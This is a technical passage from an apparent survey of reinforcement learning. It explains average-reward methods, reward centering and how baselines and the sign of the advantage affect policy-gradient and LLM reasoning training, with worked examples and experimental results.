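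Subtracting the average also penalizes wasted time. If a learner receives an average reward of 2 per step, a step that achieves nothing has a differential reward of 0 − 2 = −2, because the learner could have used that step to get 2. Designers had been producing a similar effect by setting step penalties by hand. Schwartz objects that choosing the right penalty requires knowing how well the best policy does, which the learner is supposed to find out. With R-learning, the designer can give neutral events a reward of zero and let the algorithm determine the penalty.

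### Rewards below the going rate

Differential rewards are measured against the learner's average reward per step, which changes as the learner improves. For a learner that averages 2 per step, a reward of 3 is one above average. If it discovers a loop that earns 5 per step, the same reward is two below. In a harsh environment with an average of −5, a reward of −3 would be two above. Differential rewards average zero by construction, so unless all rewards are equal, some are negative even if the designer never assigns a negative reward. The average reward is therefore one candidate for hedonic zero, if feelings resemble differential rewards at all.

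A below-average reward need not produce a negative temporal-difference error. Once the learner in the two-state loop has learned the differential values, the step from B to A yields a reward of 1, compared with an average of 2, but the error is 1 − 2 + 0.5 − (−0.5) = 0 because the learner predicted that reward.

Average-reward learning is the clearest case of an algorithm built on differences, yet it cannot work without an estimate of the reward level. If $\bar R$ stayed at zero in the two-state loop, the value terms would cancel around the loop and the errors would add up to 3 + 1 = 4, whatever the values were. The learner's values would then keep rising with every trip. The learner can ignore the reward level when choosing actions only because it tracks that level separately.

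### Learning the average from errors

Schwartz did not prove that R-learning converges to the right answer. A later method, RVI Q-learning, came with a proof, but it replaces $\bar R$ with a function of the learner's own action values, such as the value of one chosen action in one chosen state. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, removed the need for such a reference. Their *Differential Q-learning* computes a single error and uses it for both updates:

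$$\delta = \left[r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right] - \left[\bar R + Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to the action's value and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar R$. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast $\bar R$ changes relative to the values. Around the two-state loop, the errors add up to 4 − 3 = +1 if $\bar R$ is 1.5, which raises $\bar R$, and to 4 − 5 = −1 if $\bar R$ is 2.5, which lowers it.

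The learner can make this update after every action, including exploratory ones. If an exploratory action is 3 worse than the best one, R-learning's formula for the average would give an error of −3 each time, because it compares the outcome with the value of the best action. Differential Q-learning compares the outcome with the value of the action taken, so once the learner knows that value, the error is zero and the average doesn't change.

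This matters for *off-policy* learning, in which the learner follows one policy while learning about another. Wan and colleagues tested a related method, Differential TD-learning, on a task with two loops of five steps each. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 at the end of the loop. The learner had to evaluate a policy that chooses each loop half the time, which earns an average of 1.5/5 = 0.3 per step, but its data came from a policy that went left 90% of the time. A plain running average of the rewards in that data would settle at 0.22.

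A common correction for off-policy data weights each update by the target policy's probability of taking the action divided by the behavior policy's, here 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for left and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for right. This makes a running average of rewards less accurate, because the weights correct for how often the learner takes each action but not for how often it visits each state. The reward of 1 gets a weight of 0.56, but the reward of 2 comes at a step where the learner has no choice, so its weight is 1. The estimate would settle at (0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 2)/5 = 0.14.

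The temporal-difference error avoids this because the Bellman equation has to hold in each state separately, however often the learner visits it. The values carry the delayed reward of 2 back to the state where the learner made its choice, which has a weight of 5. In the experiment, the errors in the average reward and in the differences between values both went to zero.

The proof uses a link between the two updates. Every change to $\bar R$ is $\eta$ times a change to one entry in the table of values, so the total change in $\bar R$ is $\eta$ times the total change in the table. In the two-state loop, suppose everything starts at zero and $\eta = 1$. When $\bar R$ reaches 2, the values must add up to 2, which makes them 1.5 and 0.5. Adding 100 to every reward raises both values by 50, to 51.5 and 50.5, so their gap is still 1. The values therefore contain an offset that depends on the reward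 level. Wan and colleagues remove it with a second estimator that learns the average of the values themselves.

One experiment compared Differential Q-learning with RVI Q-learning on a task called Access-Control Queuing. Customers with priorities of 1, 2, 4 and 8 queue for ten servers, and the learner accepts or rejects the customer at the front. Accepting earns a reward equal to the priority, and rejecting earns 0. Accepting everyone averages about 2.2 per step, while the best policy gets close to 2.7, so the learner has to discover that it should sometimes reject a customer to keep a server free for a higher-priority one. Both algorithms typically rose from 2.2 to about 2.6. But Differential Q-learning did so over a wide range of settings, while RVI Q-learning depended heavily on which of the 88 state–action pairs served as its reference. The best references were pairs that a good policy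 visits often, and a designer cannot know in advance which pairs those are.

### Reward centering

Most reinforcement learning programs still use discounting. Naik and colleagues brought the same subtraction to these programs, starting from a result that David Blackwell published in 1962. The discounted value of a state splits into three parts:

$$v^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + v(s) + e^\gamma(s)$$

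The level $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every state, $v(s)$ is the differential value, and $e^\gamma(s)$ is a remainder that goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The table applies this to the two-state loop, and its last two columns are positive for A and negative for B.

| $\gamma$ | Value of A | Value of B | Level | Differential value | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.667 | 3.333 | 4 | ±0.5 | ±0.167 |
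| 0.9 | 20.526 | 19.474 | 20 | ±0.5 | ±0.026 |
| 0.99 | 200.503 | 199.497 | 200 | ±0.5 | ±0.003 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a prediction that is off by 1% is wrong by about 2, twice the gap between the states. *Reward centering* subtracts an estimate of the average from each reward, so that the learner has to predict only the small parts:

$$\delta = (r - \bar R) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The advantages do not change, because the level already canceled out of them. The critic improves because it no longer has to learn a large number separately for every state. A neural network could store the level in a bias weight, a constant that it adds to every prediction. But the network learns that weight together with all the others, so Naik and colleagues expect this to be less efficient than estimating the level separately. PopArt instead rescales the learner's targets, and a program could use both methods.

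The estimate of the average reward does not have to be exact, because any error shifts all the values equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An ordinary discounted learner can be seen as one whose estimate is fixed at zero.

The learner can estimate the average with a running mean of its rewards, called simple centering, or with the temporal-difference error, called value-based centering. With discounting, even the value-based estimate falls short of the average. In the two-state loop with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it settles at 1.33 instead of 2 and removes two-thirds of the level. With $\gamma = 0.99$, where the level is larger, it settles at 1.90 and removes 95% of it.

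Naik and colleagues compared two estimates of the average reward, a running mean and value-based centering, on a row of seven states where the policy being evaluated had an average reward of 0.25. Both worked well when the data came from that same policy. When the data came from a policy that favored the more rewarding end, the running mean climbed to about 0.5. The errors in the learned values fell, rose sharply as the mean overshot 0.25, and then fell again. The value-based estimate stayed much closer to 0.25.

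### Effects of the discount factor and reward shifts

The same researchers added value-based centering to Q-learning and ran it on Access-Control Queuing. Without centering, Q-learning did worse as $\gamma$ approached 1. With centering, it did at least as well at every discount factor, and for many settings it kept improving up to $\gamma = 1$. The table gives the size of the learned values in states visited late in training.

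| Method | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centering | 4.8 | 26.6 | 268 | 1,434 |
| With centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

An average reward above 2 implies a value level above 2,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. After 80,000 steps the uncentered values were still well below that level, consistent with the ramping that Schwartz described.

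They then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and subtracted that constant when scoring the results. All five versions have the same best policy, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently on each. With centering, its learning curves were nearly the same across all five.

Centering also helped on three small control tasks. In one, Catch, the learner moves a crate to catch falling fruit and receives +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Ordinary Q-learning with a linear value function did well on this task even with large discount factors. But its performance varied a great deal when the researchers shifted all the rewards up or down by a constant, so its good results had depended partly on the original rewards happening to be near zero.

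These tasks all continue forever. Naik and colleagues warn against centering rewards in episodic tasks, where a constant shift can change the best policy.

### Deep reinforcement learning in continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested centering on a larger scale, with 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. On the robot tasks they ran PPO and three algorithms that learn from stored experience: DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). On the games they ran DQN, SAC and PPO. Some robot tasks had no resets, in some the robot was reset when it fell, and in others the learner decided when to reset.

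A fall would end the episode in an episodic task, but in these tasks the learner receives a fixed penalty, usually 10, and continues to earn rewards. The learned policies often exploited this. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, SAC earned 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps when trained on the continuing task, compared with 6.2 per step and about one fall when trained on the episodic version. At 8 per step, a penalty of 10 is only slightly more than one step's reward.

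The next table gives results for Humanoid with resets after falls. Each number is the percentage change in the algorithm's margin over a random policy, so a loss of more than 100% means it did worse than random.

| Change | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add centering | +103 | +110 | +58 | +13 |
| Raise $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999, no centering | −75 | −53 | −68 | −42 |
| Raise $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999, with centering | −3 | −13 | −9 | −7 |
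| Add 100 to every reward, no centering | −106 | −132 | −114 | −46 |
| Add 100 to every reward, with centering | −3 | −8 | −3 | −2 |

Humanoid is one of the tasks where centering helped most. Across all 15 robot tasks, the average gains were 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's average comes almost entirely from Swimmer, where it gained 2,273%, and is about 7% without that task. No algorithm learned a reasonable policy on Swimmer in most runs, and a percentage gain can be huge when the original score is barely better than random. The median gains are more informative, at about 10% for DDPG, 11% for TD3, 3% for SAC and 4% for PPO. On the Atari games, DQN gained 11% on average.

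Centering brought no gain on several tasks. On Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, every change was below 1%. TD3 and SAC did not benefit on Pusher, where the arm pushes an object, and SAC scored 7% lower on a standing-up task, though the study does not count this as a real loss. Some of the small gains may also be due to tuning, because the study reports the best result for each method, and on most tasks it tested 15 combinations of discount factor and centering rate for the methods with centering but only two discount factors for those without it.

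The evidence on reward shifts is much stronger. Adding 100 to every reward lowered the score in 59 of the 60 combinations of robot task and algorithm, and centering removed nearly all of the loss on tasks with resets. The results for $\gamma$ are more mixed. On small tasks, centering had made values of $\gamma$ near 1 safe, but on the robot tasks some scores still fell. On the standing-up task, SAC lost about half its margin over a random policy when $\gamma$ rose to 0.999, with or without centering.

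Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu also compared ways of estimating the average reward. Using the temporal-difference error worked best overall, but the running mean did surprisingly well even for off-policy algorithms. This would make sense if the stored experience came mostly from policies similar to the current one, with similar average rewards. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the simpler running mean.

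### Later work

In a neural network, the estimate of the average reward, $\bar R$, can become unstable. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace this to the link between $\bar R$ and the values. In a table, an error of $\delta$ changes the stored value by exactly $\alpha\delta$. In a network, the change depends on the inputs and on all the weights they share. For a linear value function, it is $\alpha\delta$ times the squared length of the input vector, so an input with a squared length of 4 changes the value by $4\alpha\delta$. The estimated average and the values then become inconsistent, and the errors accumulate.

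Their remedy is to update the network first, measure how much its predictions actually changed, divide by the step size, and use the result in place of $\delta$ when updating $\bar R$. On the Atari game Breakout, the usual update could make the average-reward estimate diverge, and the new one kept it stable. On Pong, the usual update was already stable, but the new one still improved the score of Q-learning with centering. Each comparison of scores used only one game and eight runs per method.

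Other recent work deals with actions that take different amounts of time. *ReBound* (2026) trains a driving program that continues after a crash instead of starting a new episode. The program subtracts the average reward per step for every step that recovery takes, so it subtracts more for a slow recovery than for a quick one.

*ProRL* (2026) centers rewards in a recommendation system whose sequences vary in length, where centering is meant to change the best policy. Without centering, each extra recommendation brought a positive reward on average, so the system could raise its total reward by making sequences longer. After centering, an extra recommendation of average quality adds nothing to the total.

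## Why positive and negative advantages have different effects

A baseline that is too low makes most learning signals positive, and one that is too high makes most of them negative. The average update is the same in both cases because the baseline cancels out. But each actual update is based on a single action, and it does depend on the baseline. The learner then chooses its next action with the changed policy, so a small difference in the first update can change all the experience that follows.

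### One update with three actions

Suppose a softmax policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the step size is 1. When the learner takes action $a$ and the signal is $A$, its preference for $a$ changes by $A(1-\pi(a))$, and its preference for each other action $b$ changes by $-A\,\pi(b)$. If it takes the first action and receives a signal of +1, its three preferences change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. A signal of −1 reverses the sign of each change.

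The last column of the table gives the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. The original policy has an entropy of 0.90, and the maximum for three actions is 1.10.

| Action taken | Signal | New probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.74, 0.18, 0.07 | 0.73 |
| First | −1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Third | +1 | 0.41, 0.28, 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Third | −1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 | 0.69 |

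When the policy samples its most likely action, a positive advantage concentrates probability on that action and lowers entropy, while a negative advantage spreads probability over the other actions and raises entropy. For a rare action the effects on entropy are reversed, since penalizing it leaves even more probability for the most likely action. The policy samples its most likely action most often, so the first case is the usual one.

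A positive signal also makes the learner more likely to repeat the action and receive the same signal again, while a negative signal makes a repeat less likely. A negative signal gives no information about which other action is better, so the learner shifts toward the other actions it already preferred. In the second row, for example, the second action gains 0.14 and the third only 0.02.

### Equal variance, different learning

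Chung and colleagues separated this effect from variance. The variance of an update depends only on how far the baseline $b$ is from the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathrm{Var}(b^*) + \mathbb{E}[z^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

Here $z$ is again the gradient of the log-probability. Baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below $b^*$ therefore produce equally noisy updates with the same average.

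They tried both on a task with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started with an 88% chance of taking the worst action and a 0.6% chance of taking the best. It used natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy adds the signal divided by $\pi(a)$ to the preference for the action taken. With the high baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action, though sometimes slowly. With the low baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. Some runs with $b^*$ itself also ended at the 0.7 action.

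Chung and colleagues call the tendency to repeat whatever was tried *committal* behavior. In a simple example with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the signals are +2 and +1, so even the worthless action gets a positive signal. With a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts at 50%, consecutive choices of the worse action lower the chance of choosing the better one to 27%, 16%, 9%, 6% and so on. The chance falls so fast that the learner has about a 24% probability of never trying the better action, however long it runs. In Chung and colleagues' own simulation with this baseline, between 5% and 22% of runs ended at the worse action, and larger step sizes gave worse results.

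Any baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because the better action then has a positive signal and the worse one a negative signal, so either update makes the better action more likely. In the task with three actions, Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads the learner to the best action with probability 1, although with higher variance than $b^*$. The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it may lie below 0.7, in which case the second-best action gains probability every time the learner takes it.

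This helps explain why the mean reward works well in practice even when its updates are noisier than those of $b^*$. As a policy improves, its good actions become likely and their gradients shrink, so the mean reward is usually higher than $b^*$ and its updates are less committal.

The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the farthest room. With a baseline 1 below $b^*$, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the learner kept a more varied policy and collected more reward, but did not fully settle on the best route.

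The proof of permanent lock-in applies to natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient with two actions, Chung and colleagues prove that the learner eventually finds the better one, but with a low baseline it can stay near the worse one for a very long time. They show that the lock-in depends on the learner collecting its own data. If a separate policy keeps trying every action often enough, and the algorithm reweights the updates to correct for the difference between the two policies, even natural policy gradient finds the best action with any bounded baseline.

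### The committal rate

How fast is too fast? Jincheng Mei and colleagues proposed a measure, the *committal rate*, which *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* uses to explain why a value baseline helps. Suppose that by chance the learner takes the same action $a$ at every step. The committal rate is the largest power of $t$ at which the probability of doing anything else still shrinks:

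$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{k \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^k\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\right\}$$

If the probability of the other actions falls like $1/t$, the rate is 1. If it falls like $1/t^2$, the rate is 2, and if it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

The boundary between safe and unsafe is a rate of 1. Suppose the chance of trying something else at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. The chance of having tried nothing else after $n$ steps is then

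$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\dots\times\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

which goes to zero, so the learner is certain to try another action at some point. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the product goes to 1/2, and half of all learners repeat the same action forever.

With positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate. Each repetition of an action adds at least a fixed amount to its preference, so the probabilities of the other actions fall exponentially. Subtracting the policy's value from the reward reduces the rate to exactly 1. As an action's probability approaches 1, the policy's value approaches that action's reward, so the signal shrinks along with the probability of choosing any other action. When the learner tries a better action, that action gets a positive signal. The policy's value then rises above the reward of the previously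 preferred action, which starts to get negative signals.

This explains the earlier guarantee that a learner with a value baseline and suitable step sizes finds the best action. *The Role of Baselines* also shows that, with the exact value as the baseline, the expected shortfall after $t$ updates is at most a constant divided by $t$. The constant can be very large. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the learner started with an 88% chance of taking an action worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. It needed about 8 million updates to move away from that action. A trained critic or a group average only approximates the exact value, so the guarantee does not apply directly to practical programs.

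### Training language models on successes or failures alone

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a baseline of 0 gives advantages of 1 and 0, so the model learns only from correct answers. A baseline of 1 gives advantages of 0 and −1, so it learns only from wrong answers. If the current model wrote the answers, both baselines give the same expected update.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared these two extremes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. The positive-only version gave each correct answer a signal of +1 and discarded the rest, and the negative-only version gave each wrong answer −1. (They had to switch off advantage normalization, which would have turned these identical signals into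 zeros.)

The next table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in $k$ attempts. MATH is a standard set of school competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, $k=1$ | MATH, $k=256$ | AIME 2025, $k=1$ | AIME 2025, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
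| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

A model trained only on its failures improved its single-attempt score on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as with full GRPO, and kept its ability to find rare solutions. The model trained only on successes lost some of that ability and solved fewer MATH problems in 256 attempts than before training. Its entropy also dropped quickly, while the failure-trained model's entropy stayed near its original level. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3.3 points is a single problem.

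The two expected updates were not exactly equal in this program, which made four updates per batch, averaged over the tokens of each answer and used PPO's clipping. PPO and GRPO also had a small KL penalty, while the one-sided methods had none. Still, the one-sided methods differed from each other as the softmax example would predict.

Learning from mistakes works here because the model has already learned a good deal of mathematics. When training lowers the probability of a wrong step, most of that probability moves to steps that were already likely, and many of these are right. Tokens with probability near 1, such as those required by ordinary grammar, keep nearly the same probability even when they appear in a wrong answer, because the update contains the factor $1-\pi$. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar result with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" phase. Trained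 without that phase on negative signals alone, it reached 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% that it scores with thinking. Training on positive signals alone brought no improvement.

After hundreds of updates, though, the model trained only on negative signals got noticeably worse. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the positive signal at a tenth of its usual size. The resulting signals, +0.1 and −1, have the same ratio as those from a baseline of about 0.91. The model trained this way scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256.

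*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed negative signals from GRPO and changed nothing else. One of the tasks was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Without the negative signals, entropy collapsed, the model tried fewer different equations over the course of training, and its answers stopped getting longer.

They trace the effect on length to the token that ends a response. When a model finishes with a wrong answer, the negative signal lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the one that ends it. Some of that probability shifts to continuing, for instance with "Wait" and another check. In a toy version, a learner could guess among 100 actions or stop, and was initially likely to stop. With negative signals, its average number of guesses rose from 15 to 45 until it found the right action, and then fell.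 Without negative signals, the learner failed to improve.

Longer searching helps only if the model can recognize a right answer. Setlur and colleagues found that negative signals helped far less with multiplying long numbers, where their model could not check its own work well. Their theorem about entropy is similarly limited, because it assumes that the model's most likely action is wrong, as in the second row of the softmax table.

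### Conflicting results on entropy

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree with these results. *EAPO* (2026) trained models on open-ended questions and found that using only positive or only negative signals made them worse. When both were used, the weight on negative signals had more influence on exploration and the highest score reached, while the weight on positive signals had more influence on stability. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found about the effects of negative signals, but not their finding that negative signals suffice. The difference may be because a mathematics answer is right or wrong, while a low-scoring open-ended answer may still be partly good, and lowering its probability makes the good parts less likely too.

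The other apparent conflict is sharper. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, report that adjusting the positive signals *raises* entropy and adjusting the negative ones *lowers* it. They started from signals of +1 and −1 and made them depend on the share $p$ of correct answers to each question:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

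With $\beta = 0$, the signals are always +1 and −1. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gives the same signals as GRPO, which are largest for rare successes and rare failures. Gu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for only the positive signals or only the negative ones.

They therefore kept both signs but changed which successes and failures count most. The adjusted positive signals shift weight from common successes on easy questions to rare successes on hard ones, and the adjusted negative signals shift it from common failures to rare ones. In the softmax table, reinforcing a rare action raises entropy, while penalizing one lowers it. Their results thus fit the same arithmetic as those of Zhu and colleagues, if we consider how likely each answer was as well as the sign of its signal.

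Both adjustments improved accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, one with more entropy and the other with less. A uniform entropy bonus helped less than the positive adjustment. High entropy alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because it can mean either that a model has several good approaches or that it still uses bad ones.

### Learning from another policy's mistakes

In all these experiments the models learned mainly from their own fresh answers. Developers often want to reuse older answers, because generating and grading new ones takes time. Data from a policy other than the current one is called *off-policy*, and the advice about positive and negative signals is reversed when training on it.

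One reason is that repeated negative updates do not shrink. Suppose a policy takes one of two actions with probability 0.5, the step size is 1, and the program applies the same stored example ten times. Each update to the learner's preference is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the stored action. With a signal of +1, $p$ rises and the updates shrink, so $p$ is 91% after ten updates. With a signal of −1, $p$ falls and the updates grow toward full size, so $p$ ends at 0.02%. A learner that generates its own data would by then almost never take the action, so the penalties would stop, but a program that reuses a stored example can keep penalizing the action however rare it becomes.

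*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of the loss. The positive-reward term is smallest when the policy matches the rewarded examples. The negative-reward term has no lower limit, because making a penalized answer less likely always reduces it further. Gu and colleagues warn that penalizing wrong answers can also make correct ones less likely, since the two often share long passages.

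The other reason is that the baseline no longer cancels out. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ the policy in training. For a softmax policy, lowering the baseline by $\delta$ changes the average update to the preference for an action $y$ by

$$\delta\,[\mu(y) - \pi(y)]$$

When the learner trains on its own data, $\mu = \pi$ and the change is zero, consistent with the baseline proof. Otherwise, a lower baseline moves the learner toward the policy that produced the data, and a higher one moves it away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret lowering the baseline as adding some imitation of the data to ordinary learning.

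*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) gives a formula for the policy such a learner ends up with. Suppose the data policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.6, 0 and 1. Its average reward is 0.46. The formula then gives the following results.

| Baseline | Signals | Final probabilities | Final average reward |
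|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0, 1 | 0.78, 0, 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, −0.3, 0.7 | 0.84, 0, 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 0.46 | 0.14, −0.46, 0.54 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 |

With the average reward as the baseline, the learner locks onto the first action because it is so common in the data, and permanently loses the best action. With a baseline of 0, it keeps both. If it then gathers new data with its new policy and repeats the process, the probability of the best action reaches 56% after four rounds and continues to rise. This is the opposite of the on-policy case, where a low baseline caused the lock-in.

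Arnal and colleagues prove that any baseline below the average reward of the policy that produced the data gives a new policy at least as good as that one. If the baseline is at or above that average, the guarantee fails and the final policy usually chooses only one action. A very low baseline keeps the guarantee but makes learning slow.

They tested this on language models by training Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on MATH problems with rewards of 1 and −1. They refreshed the policy that wrote the answers only once every 250 updates. With the group average as the baseline, all seven runs of Llama 8B collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, a twentieth of the gap between the two rewards, made training stable. Raising it above the average made training collapse sooner.

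*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the arithmetic for rewards of 1 and 0. With the group average as the baseline, correct and wrong answers have equal total weight. If half the answers are correct and the offset is −0.1, the signals change from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.6 and −0.4, so successes have one and a half times the weight of failures. (The paper lists the offset that Arnal and colleagues recommend as 0.01, but their own text recommends about −0.1.)

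Zhu and colleagues therefore got good results by shifting the weight strongly toward failures, while Arnal and colleagues did so by shifting it slightly toward successes. The task and model family can't easily explain this difference, because both groups used MATH problems and Qwen models, and Arnal and colleagues saw the same collapse with Qwen as with Llama. The clearest difference between the studies is the age of the data. Zhu and colleagues made four updates before generating new answers, and Arnal and colleagues made 250. A study that varied only this number would show whether it explains the different results.

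### How PPO's clipping treats the two signs

PPO was designed to make several updates from each batch of data, and it limits the damage that old data can do. For each action or token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the data. It then maximizes

$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right]$$

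where the clip function cuts the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) writes out the resulting update. The gradient of the log-probability gets a factor of $\rho A$, unless the policy has already moved far enough in the direction of the signal, in which case the factor is zero.

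| Ratio $\rho$ | Factor for $A = +1$ | Factor for $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 |

In the example with the stored action, clipping would stop both kinds of repetition after a single update, when $p$ had reached 62% or 38%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so clipping slows the negative spiral but doesn't rule it out.

The signs differ most in the bottom row. The factor for a positive signal never exceeds $1.2A$, but the factor for a negative signal has no limit. If updates from other examples make a penalized token five times as likely as before, its update becomes five times as strong. This corrects the policy when it drifts toward a known mistake, but a few such tokens can dominate a batch.

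Clipping also limits how much rare successes are reinforced. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its positive updates stop, while one with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Both are increases of about 20%, but the rare token gains very little probability. DAPO, the modification of GRPO described earlier, therefore clips increases less tightly than decreases to keep entropy from collapsing.

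The number of updates per batch determines how often this matters. *What are Key Factors* uses it to resolve a dispute about whether training should concentrate on tokens the model is unsure of. One group, using 16 updates per batch, had found that this helped, while another, using 2, had found that unlikely tokens made training unstable. The spread of $\rho$ is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, so it is about nine times as large for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.9. Unlikely tokens go unclipped and dominate the gradient when there are few updates, but clipping removes much of their influence when there are many.

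Setting the baseline at the lowest possible reward avoids negative signals, but it carries a risk besides the extra variance described earlier. When the learner trains on its own fresh data, every action it tries becomes more likely unless it earns the lowest possible reward, so a learner with limited samples may settle on a mediocre action. With old data, the same baseline is the cautious choice because it keeps the learner close to behavior that has already been tested.

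## Initial values and reward offsets in exploration

A low baseline can make a policy-gradient learner settle on whatever it tries first. Low starting estimates can do the same in methods such as Q-learning, which choose actions by comparing their estimated values. A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. If all the estimates start too low, the estimate for the first action it tries rises above the others, and the learner keeps choosing that action. If they all start too high, each action's estimate drops when the learner tries it, which leaves the untried actions with the highest estimates. Setting the estimates high on purpose, a technique called *optimistic initial values*, makes a learner explore without random choices.

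Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this with a ten-armed bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly chooses among ten actions with noisy rewards. The average rewards of the ten actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so does the noise, so a starting estimate of +5 is far too high for almost any action. After each try, the learner moves the action's estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward. A first reward of 1 lowers the estimate from 5 to 4.6, which is below the 5 of every untried action, so the learner almost always tries all ten actions in its first ten steps. It then goes through them several more times, because the starting estimate still has a weight of 35% after ten tries of an action.

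Sutton and Barto compared this greedy learner with one that started at 0 and chose at random 10% of the time, averaging over 2,000 bandits. The optimistic learner did worse at first, while it was exploring, and better later. The other learner never stopped choosing at random, so it could pick the best action at most 91% of the time. Optimistic starting estimates encourage exploration only until they fade, so they don't help the learner explore again if the rewards change later.

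### Shifting the rewards instead of the starting values

A designer can get the same effect by starting the estimates at zero and lowering every reward. Consider two Q-learners with the same step size in a continuing task. The first receives $r + c$ and starts with all its estimates at 0. The second receives $r$ and starts at $-k$, where $k = c/(1-\gamma)$ is the amount by which the shift raises every true value. At the start, the first learner's estimates $Q_1$ are exactly $k$ above the second learner's estimates $Q_2$. If both now have the same experience, the first learner's error is

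$$r + c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_1(s',a') - Q_1(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_2(s',a') - Q_2(s,a) + (c + \gamma k - k)$$

The last bracket is zero, so both learners make the same update and the gap stays at $k$. Their estimates always rank the actions the same way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lowering each reward by 0.05 has the same effect as starting all the estimates 5 higher.

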